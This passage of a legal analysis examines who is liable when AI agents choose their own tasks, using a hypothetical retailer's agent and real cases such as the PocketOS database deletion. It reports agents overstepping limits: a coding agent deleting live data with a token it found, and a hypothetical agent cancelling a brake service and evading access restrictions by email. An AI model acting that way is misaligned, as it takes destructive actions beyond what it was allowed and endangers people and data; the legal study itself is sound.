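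| It was dealing with an AI agent | The contract still binds the retailer | It depends on what the retailer had led suppliers to believe about the agent |
| The retailer allowed the agent only to request quotes | The courier probably cannot enforce the contract | The agent had neither actual nor apparent authority |

The two views differ most when the courier suspected nothing and the retailer had done little to present the agent as a buyer. Actual authority would be hard to establish. An employee told to cut delivery complaints, and given access to email, shift schedules and fleet records, would hardly assume they could commit the company to a courier for a year. They might reasonably book a single delivery, especially if managers had accepted such bookings before. If the retailer had introduced the agent to suppliers as its buyer but secretly capped its spending, *Kidd* suggests the courier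 could ignore the cap.

The courier that knew about the quotes-only rule has a weak case on either view, though it may not fail because of Article 8 of the Model Law. To use Article 8, the retailer would first have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the contract. A court might find that hiring a courier is fairly predictable for an agent with email access and a target for reducing delivery complaints. The retailer would then have to rely on ordinary contract law, which Article 8 leaves intact. The courier might cite *Quoine* and argue that the retailer was mistaken only about how its software would behave. The retailer would answer that the courier knew the retailer had not agreed to anything.

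A high price does not prove that the courier knew something was wrong. The courier could not safely take advantage of the agent accepting a quote with an obvious extra zero, but if the agent merely bargained badly, the retailer has made a poor deal, as human buyers sometimes do. If the courier was also using an AI agent, perhaps no human on either side noticed the price, and a court would face the question that *Quoine* left open.

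The operations manager may learn of the contract only when the first invoice arrives. If the retailer keeps sending furniture with the courier after that, it will probably have ratified the contract under the authority rules, even if the agent had no power to make it. On the instrument view, a contract that already binds the retailer needs no ratification, but if the first contract failed, continued use could create a new one. A retailer that wants to dispute the contract should tell the courier promptly and stop using the service.

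## Negligence and vicarious liability for acts nobody ordered

The pedestrian injured after the agent cancelled a brake service (act (c)) had no contract with the furniture retailer, so any claim would have to be in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The pedestrian could argue that the retailer was itself careless, which is negligence, or that it must answer for someone else's carelessness, which is vicarious liability. The second argument would be routine if a human clerk had cancelled the service, but when an AI agent cancels it, there may be no other person whose carelessness the retailer must answer for.

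### Who owes a duty of care

In English law, a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. The main elements are similar in the United States.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos, applied these elements to AI in its legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement covers unintended harm. It does not bind courts, but it will probably carry some weight because they have decided few cases on AI harm. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that English law needs no special liability regime for AI.

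How likely a firm is to owe a duty depends on its place in the chain. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* is a summary of the statement by Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind it. According to it, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The maker of a general-purpose model is mostly not liable if the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable.

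Breadth therefore helps a defendant here, whereas under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act a broad description can make a system high-risk. The retailer's vendor is hard to classify because it sells a finished application that has many purposes. It also hosts and updates the agent, and the Taskforce thinks a developer that issues updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. That could discourage updates, but A&O Shearman expects the effect to be small because leaving a known risk unaddressed can also lead to claims.

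### Care when nobody knows the task

A deployer can be negligent in using an agent without knowing what it will do. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether the deployer could reasonably rely on the particular agent. The deployer has to choose one that suits the job and supervise it diligently. If nobody can feasibly check individual outputs, the question becomes whether it was reasonable to start using the agent and to keep using it, which people decide even when the agent chooses its own tasks.

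Herbosch weighs precautions with the Learned Hand test, named after the judge in a US case of 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose that stopping the agent from cancelling maintenance would cost the retailer £200 a year and would remove a one-in-2,000 annual chance of an accident costing £1 million. The expected annual loss, P × L, is £500, so the retailer should have paid the £200. Nobody has a good estimate of P for a task that nobody predicted. But a cheap precaution can pass the test with only a rough guess at P, especially if it also prevents other harms.

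For the retailer, reasonable care might include:

- Choice of agent. An agent tested only on answering emails is a poor candidate for running operations. The Taskforce considers it a likely breach for a professional to adopt a new system without proper checks.
- Breadth of access. The agent needs to read fleet records to tell a customer where a van is. It does not need to change maintenance bookings.
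- Limits. A person could approve anything that affects safety or is hard to reverse.
- Monitoring. Someone could review a daily list of what the agent has changed.
- Ability to stop it. Staff should know how to halt the agent and undo its work, for instance by rebooking a cancelled service.

More supervision isn't always safer. Herbosch describes "alert fatigue", in which people who constantly override warnings stop noticing the important ones. He would slightly relax the standard of care for people overseeing repetitive work, because humans are bad at continuous attention. This is fair to an employee watching a screen, but it is a weaker excuse for the retailer, which could have reduced the agent's access instead of asking someone to watch it more closely.

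### Foreseeing the harm without the task

Each side in a lawsuit will describe the risk in the way that helps its case. Abungu (2026) observes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that claimants frame the risk generally, while defendants may concentrate on the particular event. The pedestrian would say that badly maintained vans hurt people, while the retailer would say that nobody expects complaints software to cancel a brake service.

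Courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps by an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him. The House of Lords held the defendants liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Herbosch applies the same idea to AI and requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable.

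The Taskforce's wording differs slightly from Herbosch's, referring to the kind of act rather than the kind of harm. In a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A road injury is an obvious risk of running vans, but whether an agent's cancelling a brake service was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court defines the kind of act. It sounds far-fetched if described as "sabotaging vehicle safety", but "changing bookings that keep vans off the road" is quite likely from an agent told to reduce complaints about deliveries. The Taskforce set out to describe existing law, so it probably did not mean to add a stricter test.

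Herbosch's own argument has a larger gap, because it relies on current AI being limited to specific tasks, whose harms are easy to identify. He concedes that more autonomous agents might make even the category of harm unpredictable. The retailer's agent is not limited to specific tasks, but its access is still a decent guide to the harm it can do. An agent that can alter fleet maintenance can make vans unsafe and injure people, whatever subgoal it is pursuing. This argument is harder to make for an agent with open-ended access to the internet.

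In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) argues that people should not be expected to foresee harmful AI actions, because AI often behaves unexpectedly and unlike humans. Rane sees foreseeability as depending largely on the diligence of the system's creators, and would base responsibility on how each person acted on what they knew of the system's tendencies. The weakness is that a firm that never investigates will know very little, and Rane accepts that creators currently lack incentives to investigate. Abungu also holds creators responsible, but on the ground that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' choices and so should not excuse them. But the retailer also added to the unpredictability by giving the agent a broad goal and broad access.

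### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. This can be difficult if nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce found several ways to address this problem in English law. A court can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, or experts can rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards. In *Fairchild* (2002), where science could not establish the cause of an injury, the court instead accepted proof that the breach had materially increased the risk. Courts have so far applied that exception only to personal injury.

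The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped claimants more directly, through a rebuttable presumption of causation in some AI cases. The presumption would have linked a defendant's fault to the AI's output, so a claimant would still have had to identify a fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, leaving fault-based claims mainly to national law.

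### Employees, detours and frolics

An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was not careless. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, that scope covers assigned work and conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

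A detour is a small departure from the job and usually stays within its scope. If a delivery driver goes two streets out of the way to buy lunch and hits a cyclist, the employer is normally liable. Taking the van to the seaside for the weekend is a frolic, for which the employer is normally not liable. English courts now ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the employee's authorised work. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court found the supermarket chain Morrisons not liable for an employee who had leaked colleagues' payroll data in a personal vendetta.

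An AI agent does not run personal errands or hold grudges, as an employee might. All three of the retailer's surprises arose while the agent was pursuing its assigned target. The closest thing to a frolic is perhaps an agent that an outsider has hijacked with hidden instructions. If courts applied the scope test to agents, very little of what agents do would fall outside it, and companies could be liable for more of their software's behaviour than of their employees'.

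But vicarious liability requires a wrong by another person, and an AI agent is not a person who can owe a duty or break one. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's own acts. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using AI. If the operations manager set up the agent carelessly, the retailer would be liable for the manager's carelessness.

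The law leaves a gap when an agent causes harm even though every human took reasonable care. If a clerk carelessly cancels a brake service, the retailer is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. If an agent does the same, perfect selection and supervision may be a complete defence, in which case the retailer would have reduced its liability by replacing the clerk with software.

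English law closes part of the gap through non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge just by choosing a competent helper. In the Taskforce's example, a hospital trust may be liable to a patient for a fault in an outside firm's diagnostic tool, even if the trust took every reasonable step. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. Employers also owe their staff a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, so the van's driver might have a stronger claim than the pedestrian, although the same brakes injured both.

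### Judging the agent's own conduct

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that no one should get a lower duty of care by using software in place of a person. They propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, regardless of what the defendant intended. In their view, the law sometimes takes actual intentions into account in order to protect human liberty, and programs have no liberty to protect. People could be liable as principals for what an AI does on their behalf, for supervising or training it badly, or for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks.

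The proposal does not make clear whose conduct a court should judge. A reasonable fleet clerk would not have cancelled the service, so if the court judges the agent, the retailer loses. If it judges how the retailer selected and controlled the agent, the retailer might win. The comparison with principals supports judging the agent. But when Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation, they compare a language model to a badly designed product and reject the comparison to a careless journalist. Judging the agent would close the gap, but it would require a change in the law. A human standard may also suit software poorly, since an agent can make bizarre mistakes and still cause fewer accidents than a clerk.

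*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a paper from Stanford's CodeX centre, argues that existing law can already attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people behind it. It distinguishes legal status, which AI need not have, from attribution, which assigns the AI's conduct to someone, and from governance, which covers matters such as insurance. By analogy with employment, a broad system prompt could define a scope wide enough to cover every action the agent takes in service of its mandate. More autonomy would then mean more risk for the deployer. For example, cancelling a van's brake service to keep the van on the road would fall within that scope.

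Gervais and Nay draw on two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a working server while the test environment produced missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, the agent changed its methods but never replaced its objective. In the other, pairs of agents conducted 100 simulated licence negotiations and invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay see such behaviour as purposeful enough for courts to attribute it as if it were intended.

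The first result concerns final goals, which limits its relevance to the retailer. The retailer's agent also kept its final goal, and the trouble came from a subgoal. The negotiations are closer to the retailer's case because the agents chose means that nobody had suggested. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, so a replication would be useful.

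Gervais and Nay argue that attributing wrongs to an AI agent does not make it a person in all but name, because attribution applies one legal doctrine at a time, leaves responsibility with humans and gives the AI no rights. Their argument is a good one, but it does not identify a tort for which the employer could be liable. Employer's liability depends on a tort committed by an employee, and the Restatement treats a program as an instrument. A court could extend the doctrine to cover AI agents, but the Taskforce does not think English law has done so.

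They also cite Ayres and Balkin as scholars who deny that AI can have intentions and so trace everything to a human. The criticism is a little unfair, because Ayres and Balkin would let courts ascribe intentions to AI where necessary. In the pedestrian's case, both proposals could make the retailer liable without proof that anyone there was careless.

### When the vendor is the legal agent

A software company is a legal person, so it can be a legal agent even though its product cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's applicant recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday was not the prospective employer, but a federal court in California let the claims proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring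 Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that Workday recruited people.

The court conditionally certified the age claims as a collective action in May 2025. In June 2026 it dismissed some claims and let others continue (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). The surviving disability theories include the allegation that the software relies on proxies such as employment gaps, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary. The June ruling did not decide whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

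The case could matter to the retailer's drivers if the agent's scores were discriminatory. But Workday's customers allegedly delegated candidate screening to it, whereas the retailer never asked its vendor to evaluate drivers. To apply the case, a court would have to find that the retailer delegated that evaluation by giving the agent a broad goal. *Mobley* helps the pedestrian less, because it concerns who is liable under employment discrimination statutes.

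### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent then met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It used an access token, or digital key, that it had found. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletion. The volume held the live data and recent backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9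 Seconds* (2026), although PocketOS eventually got the data back.

Most of this comes from the founder's account, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and part of it from the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence of why it acted. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. If the account is right, a court might consider the following:

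| Party | Possible carelessness | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | It left a powerful token where the agent could find it, without checking what the token allowed | It did not know the token's reach, and the host encouraged customers to use coding agents |
| Cursor, the tool's maker | It did not stop a destructive command that went beyond the task | The customer controlled the credentials and the backups |
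| Anthropic, the model's maker | Its model chose deletion instead of asking a person | It controlled neither the tool nor the token, and its model has countless uses |
| Railway, the cloud host | One request could erase live data and backups without confirmation | The request carried a valid token |

Railway and PocketOS look most at fault. A confirmation step at Railway might have stopped the deletion, and would also have guarded against human error. Railway was promoting coding agents to its customers, so it could hardly call a mistaken command from one unforeseeable. PocketOS could have restricted the token or kept a separate backup. Cursor comes next, because the maker of a programming tool should anticipate dangerous commands. The case against Anthropic is the weakest, though it would be stronger if testing had shown that the model often guessed when it had credential problems.

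Causation would be fairly easy to prove, because several of these precautions could each have saved the database. A court could reduce PocketOS's damages for its own share of the fault. The larger obstacle is that the loss was mostly financial, and Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely economic loss. PocketOS would probably have to rely on its contracts with Cursor and Railway, and its customers on their contracts with PocketOS.

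### The cancelled brake service

Suppose the agent worked out that vans in the garage cause late deliveries, and emailed the garage to cancel the service. The retailer clearly owes other road users a duty of care, and the limits on claims for economic loss do not apply because the pedestrian suffered a physical injury. The retailer gains little from pleading that the agent acted alone, and California's AB 316 bars that argument.

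The pedestrian's strongest claim may have little to do with AI. If the brakes failed three weeks later, the retailer had been sending out a van that was overdue for service, and a careful fleet operator would have noticed that, regardless of who cancelled the service. If the driver felt the brakes weakening and kept driving, the driver was negligent and the retailer is vicariously liable in the ordinary way.

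If the agent also marked the service as completed, the retailer's staff might have had no reason to suspect a problem. The claim would then depend on how the retailer set up the agent. The operations manager looks careless for letting it alter safety records without approval, and the retailer would be liable for that carelessness. The claim would not require anyone to have foreseen this particular cancellation, because removing the agent's power to change maintenance records would have been sensible anyway.

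The claim could still fail on causation. The pedestrian has to show that the mechanic would have found the fault and that working brakes would have prevented the injury or made it less serious. If the pedestrian stepped out too late for any van to stop or slow down, the cancelled service did not cause the injury.

The pedestrian might also sue the vendor, which could have made the agent ask a person before cancelling safety work. That case would be much stronger if other customers had reported similar cancellations. If both firms were at fault, they could share the damages. The model maker is further from the accident, and the pedestrian would have to show that it should have foreseen and prevented this kind of behaviour.

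The hardest version is one in which everyone was careful. The retailer chose a well-tested agent, gave it read-only access to the fleet records and required approval for bookings. The agent got around these limits by emailing the garage from the customer service mailbox, which it needed for handling complaints. The van hit the pedestrian the next morning, before any reasonable check would have revealed the problem. A negligence claim against the retailer could well fail, and the retailer would not be vicariously liable because no employee had committed a tort. The pedestrian might receive nothing unless they could rely on strict liability for a defective product, even though they would have had a good claim if a careless clerk had sent the same email.

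## Product liability for tasks the agent chose itself

If everyone at the furniture retailer was careful, the injured pedestrian may have no claim in negligence, but the company that made the AI agent could still have to pay. Product liability is strict, meaning the maker of a defective product must compensate the people it injures even if the maker took all reasonable care. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

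Product liability law holds the maker liable because the maker designs the product, knows most about its dangers, and can insure against them and add the cost to the price. A firm that only uses the product usually has fewer of these advantages, so "deployer" is not one of the basic roles in product liability. A builder who buys a defective drill is not strictly liable if it injures a passer-by, and the same is true of a retailer that licenses an AI agent.

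Product liability avoids some of the problems that self-chosen tasks cause under the AI Act, where much depends on what somebody intended the agent to do. In a product liability case, the agent's choice of task is part of how the product behaves, so a court can ask whether a safe product would behave that way.

### A new EU law with a patchy start

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than its original text stated. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

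Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the Directive, and some will clearly be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft.

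Until a late state implements the Directive, people injured there must rely on the old national rules, because a directive cannot by itself create duties for private companies. National courts must interpret those rules in line with the Directive as far as they can. Northern Ireland also has to implement it (CMS, *Transposition Time*). In the rest of the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is uncertain whether standalone software counts.

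### Software and the people who answer for it

The Directive settles that question for the EU by listing software as a product. The recitals in the full text as adopted, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), do not bind courts but help them interpret the articles. Under them, software is a product however a firm supplies it, so an agent that runs on the vendor's servers is a product. Information is not a product, so the Directive would not cover an e-book with a dangerous recipe. If the vendor argued that its agent merely sent the garage information in an email, that argument should fail, because the pedestrian is complaining about what the software did, not about the content of a file.

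Several firms can be liable for a defective agent:

- The manufacturer of the whole product comes first. The recitals treat the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer.
- The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, a firm that stores and ships the product can be liable.
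- A distributor is liable only if no such firm in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

If two or more of them are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one.

Anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. If the retailer had built the agent itself, it would have become the manufacturer when it first used the agent in its business. Januschewsky, who writes software tools for personal use at work, regards them as unaffected because they never reach the market. That conclusion seems hasty, since the Directive also covers products that a business puts into service without selling them. Januschewsky is more convincing in saying that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT is only a user.

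If the retailer's agent builds another agent from a rented model, for instance to review the drivers every Monday, that may count as the retailer developing a product for its own use. The own-use rule would then have the odd result of making the retailer strictly liable for something it did not know it had made.

### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it protects the pedestrian even though they never used the agent. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 matter for AI agents:

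- The product's presentation affects how safe people may expect it to be. The vendor's brochures therefore matter here too, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine.
- A court has to consider any ability to learn or acquire new features after the sale.
- It also has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will connect, which for the retailer's agent include the fleet records.

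Under the Directive's recitals on learning, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. This is the closest the Directive comes to mentioning self-chosen tasks. Article 7 still requires a lack of safety, and an agent that unexpectedly books an expensive hotel isn't unsafe. Without that requirement, the recitals could make the vendor liable for almost anything unexpected.

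Foreseeable use concerns what people do with a product. In this case, people gave an agent a broad goal and access to business systems, which is what the vendor sells it for. The agent itself then chose to manage brakes, which was the product's behaviour rather than a customer's use of it. The vendor would therefore gain little by arguing that nobody could foresee a customer using a complaints agent to manage brakes.

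### Control after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after it put the product on the market. The new Directive keeps this defence except where the defect was within the manufacturer's control and came from software or a lack of necessary safety updates. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another firm. It also controls components that it supplies or allows others to supply.

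Because the vendor of a hosted agent can change the agent at any time, the vendor cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect first appeared after an update or through learning. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer does not consent to a customer connecting a tool merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to prohibit it. The vendor is therefore not liable for a fault in the retailer's fleet database, though it can still be liable for what its agent does with the data.

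Another defence, the development-risk defence, is available if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was in the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer actually knew. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law omits this defence, while Germany, the Netherlands and several other states keep it. The defence would be hard to use for tasks the agent chose itself, because developers already know that agents can pursue goals by unexpected means, even if the vendor never imagined a cancelled brake service.

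### Help with proof

The Directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but eases it in several ways. A court must presume that a product is defective if any of these conditions is met:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has presented a plausible case.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.
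- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances caused the damage.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive.

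The pedestrian could use the disclosure rule to obtain the vendor's test results, but the retailer may hold the agent's activity logs, and national law determines when someone who is not a party to the case must hand over evidence. A breach of the AI Act might not help the pedestrian much either. If the agent is high-risk because it evaluates workers, the rules it broke may have been meant to protect drivers from unfair treatment rather than to prevent road injuries.

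The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A polite, well-written email to a garage is less obviously a malfunction, even if its consequences are worse.

### When a business user becomes the manufacturer

A business user becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service or makes it available to others. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the Directive applies its own test, which has two parts:

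1. The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

Connecting the fleet records probably does not meet this test, because the vendor sells the agent to work with such records. The result might be different if the vendor had blocked the agent from changing maintenance bookings and the retailer's staff had removed the block.

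How the rule applies to hosted agents is less clear. Under the recitals, a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can update it. Read literally, this would mean that a customer could never modify a hosted agent "outside the manufacturer's control", and the rule would hardly ever apply to modern software. A better test seems to be whether the vendor made, authorised or consented to the particular modification.

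The recitals also cover substantial modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning. They treat the modified product as entering the market or going into service when the change happens, which restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. This might also bring an agent sold before December 2026 under the new rules if its later learning substantially modified it.

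Even so, only a person or organisation can become a manufacturer in this way. If an agent changes itself, the vendor is still the manufacturer and remains liable for defects that arise from software under its control. If the agent only picks a new subgoal and keeps the same model, tools and memory, the product has arguably not changed. A court can then just ask whether the product the vendor sold was safe.

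Article 25 of the AI Act can make a firm the provider of a high-risk system, but its triggers differ from the Directive's, and the same event can have different results:

| Event | Article 25 of the AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses an ordinary agent to rank job applicants | It becomes the provider | It probably remains a user, because the new purpose creates no physical hazard |
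| The retailer removes a block on changing maintenance bookings | It remains a deployer, if the agent is still not high-risk | It may become a manufacturer |
| The retailer sells an agent that is not high-risk under its own name | Article 25 does not apply | It becomes a manufacturer |
| The agent starts to score drivers by itself | Possibly nobody becomes the new provider | The vendor remains the manufacturer |

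### The American dispute over software

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. It distinguishes manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from its intended design, from design defects and failures to warn. The last two matter most for AI agents, since a vendor's customers generally receive the same model. The pedestrian could claim that the vendor should have designed the agent to ask before cancelling safety work, or should have warned customers how freely the agent interprets a goal.

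First, the pedestrian would have to show that the agent is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability defines products mainly as tangible goods, but includes other items if people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a mushroom guide were not a product, although two readers became seriously ill after relying on them. The court suggested in passing that software might be different. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court refused to treat a tool for assessing defendants' risk before trial as a product. An AI agent that cancels bookings is a better candidate than either, because it takes actions as well as supplying information.

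*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known decision on whether an AI application is a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The court also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app.

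The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested these conclusions. The ruling does not bind other courts, and AI companies still dispute the point. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. The distinction in *Garcia* may help OpenAI if those suits depend on the content of ChatGPT's answers, but it should help a claimant injured by an agent's actions.

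The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the dispute by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. It mainly targets developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Both conditions depend on what the deployer did, so they would not normally cover a retailer whose agent chose a harmful task by itself. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

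Some senators from both parties want to go further and make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That would affect deployers more directly, but it concerns misuse, and a task the agent chose itself may involve no misuse by anyone.

### Is a self-chosen task a defect?

American courts mainly use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and usually requires the claimant to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. California allows either test, but limits the consumer-expectations test to products that people can judge from everyday experience. The EU test is similar to the consumer-expectations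 test, but is based on the safety people are entitled to expect.

Consumer expectations may not help the pedestrian much. Most people would be surprised to learn that complaints software can stop a van's brakes from being serviced, but few have settled expectations about AI agents, and anyone who follows the news may expect some strange behaviour. If actual expectations set the standard, a bad reputation would protect the industry from liability. The EU's wording is better in this respect because it lets a court decide that people are entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect.

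Under the risk-utility test, a court is unlikely to require the vendor to remove the agent's ability to choose subgoals, because that ability is a large part of the agent's value. The pedestrian would propose a narrower change, such as making the agent ask a person before it cancels anything that affects safety. This would take a manager a few seconds in rare cases.

The agent has to recognise those cases, which is difficult. A developer can easily write a rule that stops an agent before it deletes a database, but it is harder to write one that catches an email to a garage without also stopping hundreds of harmless emails. Experts would probably disagree about how well such a rule could have worked when the vendor sold the agent.

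On either test, a self-chosen task should not be a defect in itself. If the agent had decided, unasked, to phone customers about late deliveries, nobody would call it unsafe. The better argument is that the vendor let the agent take a dangerous kind of action without an adequate check. An agent could have the same defect while doing a task a manager assigned. The claim is stronger if the agent violated a clear restriction, because a product whose safety settings fail is unsafe by almost any standard.

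The vendor's best defence is that the retailer gave the agent its access. The vendor supplied a general tool, and the retailer connected the fleet records, set the target and decided which actions needed approval. In the United States, this defence could reduce what the vendor pays, because many states divide damages according to fault. It could also defeat the claim if the retailer misused the agent in a way the vendor could not have foreseen.

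Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The vendor can still use the retailer's conduct to argue that the agent was not defective. That argument is fairly strong if the agent required approval for maintenance changes by default and the retailer turned that requirement off, but weak if the agent came with broad permissions that most customers would leave unchanged.

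### The cancelled brake service

Suppose the vendor first marketed the agent in 2027, and act (c), the cancelled brake service, leads to an accident that injures a pedestrian in Germany in 2028. The Directive covers this type of damage, and the vendor is the obvious defendant. A contract with the retailer cannot exclude the vendor's liability to the pedestrian.

The claim looks strongest in the version where everyone at the retailer was careful and the agent got around its limits by emailing the garage. The vendor cannot blame the access the retailer chose to give the agent, because the agent evaded the restrictions. The vendor could say that it never promised to control what the agent wrote in ordinary emails, but a court may well find that the public is entitled to expect an agent not to evade safety restrictions. So the pedestrian could succeed against the vendor even though the negligence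 claim against the retailer failed.

Causation is still a problem, as it was in negligence. The presumption for typical damage relies mainly on similar cases, and there may be none involving complaints agents and brakes. Whether the garage would have found the fault in time is an ordinary question about vehicle maintenance, so the rule on technical complexity may not help.

The model maker supplied a component, so it is liable only if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The pedestrian would have a reasonable argument if tests showed that the model tended to evade restrictions in many different products. The model maker could answer that the real cause was the agent's design, for instance because the vendor had not included an approval step for emails. If the vendor had used a free, open-source model released outside any commercial activity, the model's developer would not be liable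 under the Directive, but the vendor could still be.

The retailer is not liable under the Directive if it used the agent as sold, although it may have been negligent. If its staff had removed a block on maintenance changes, it might be liable as a manufacturer, and the vendor could argue that the original agent was safe. The retailer could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the agent that the change did not affect.

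### Lost shifts and an unwanted contract

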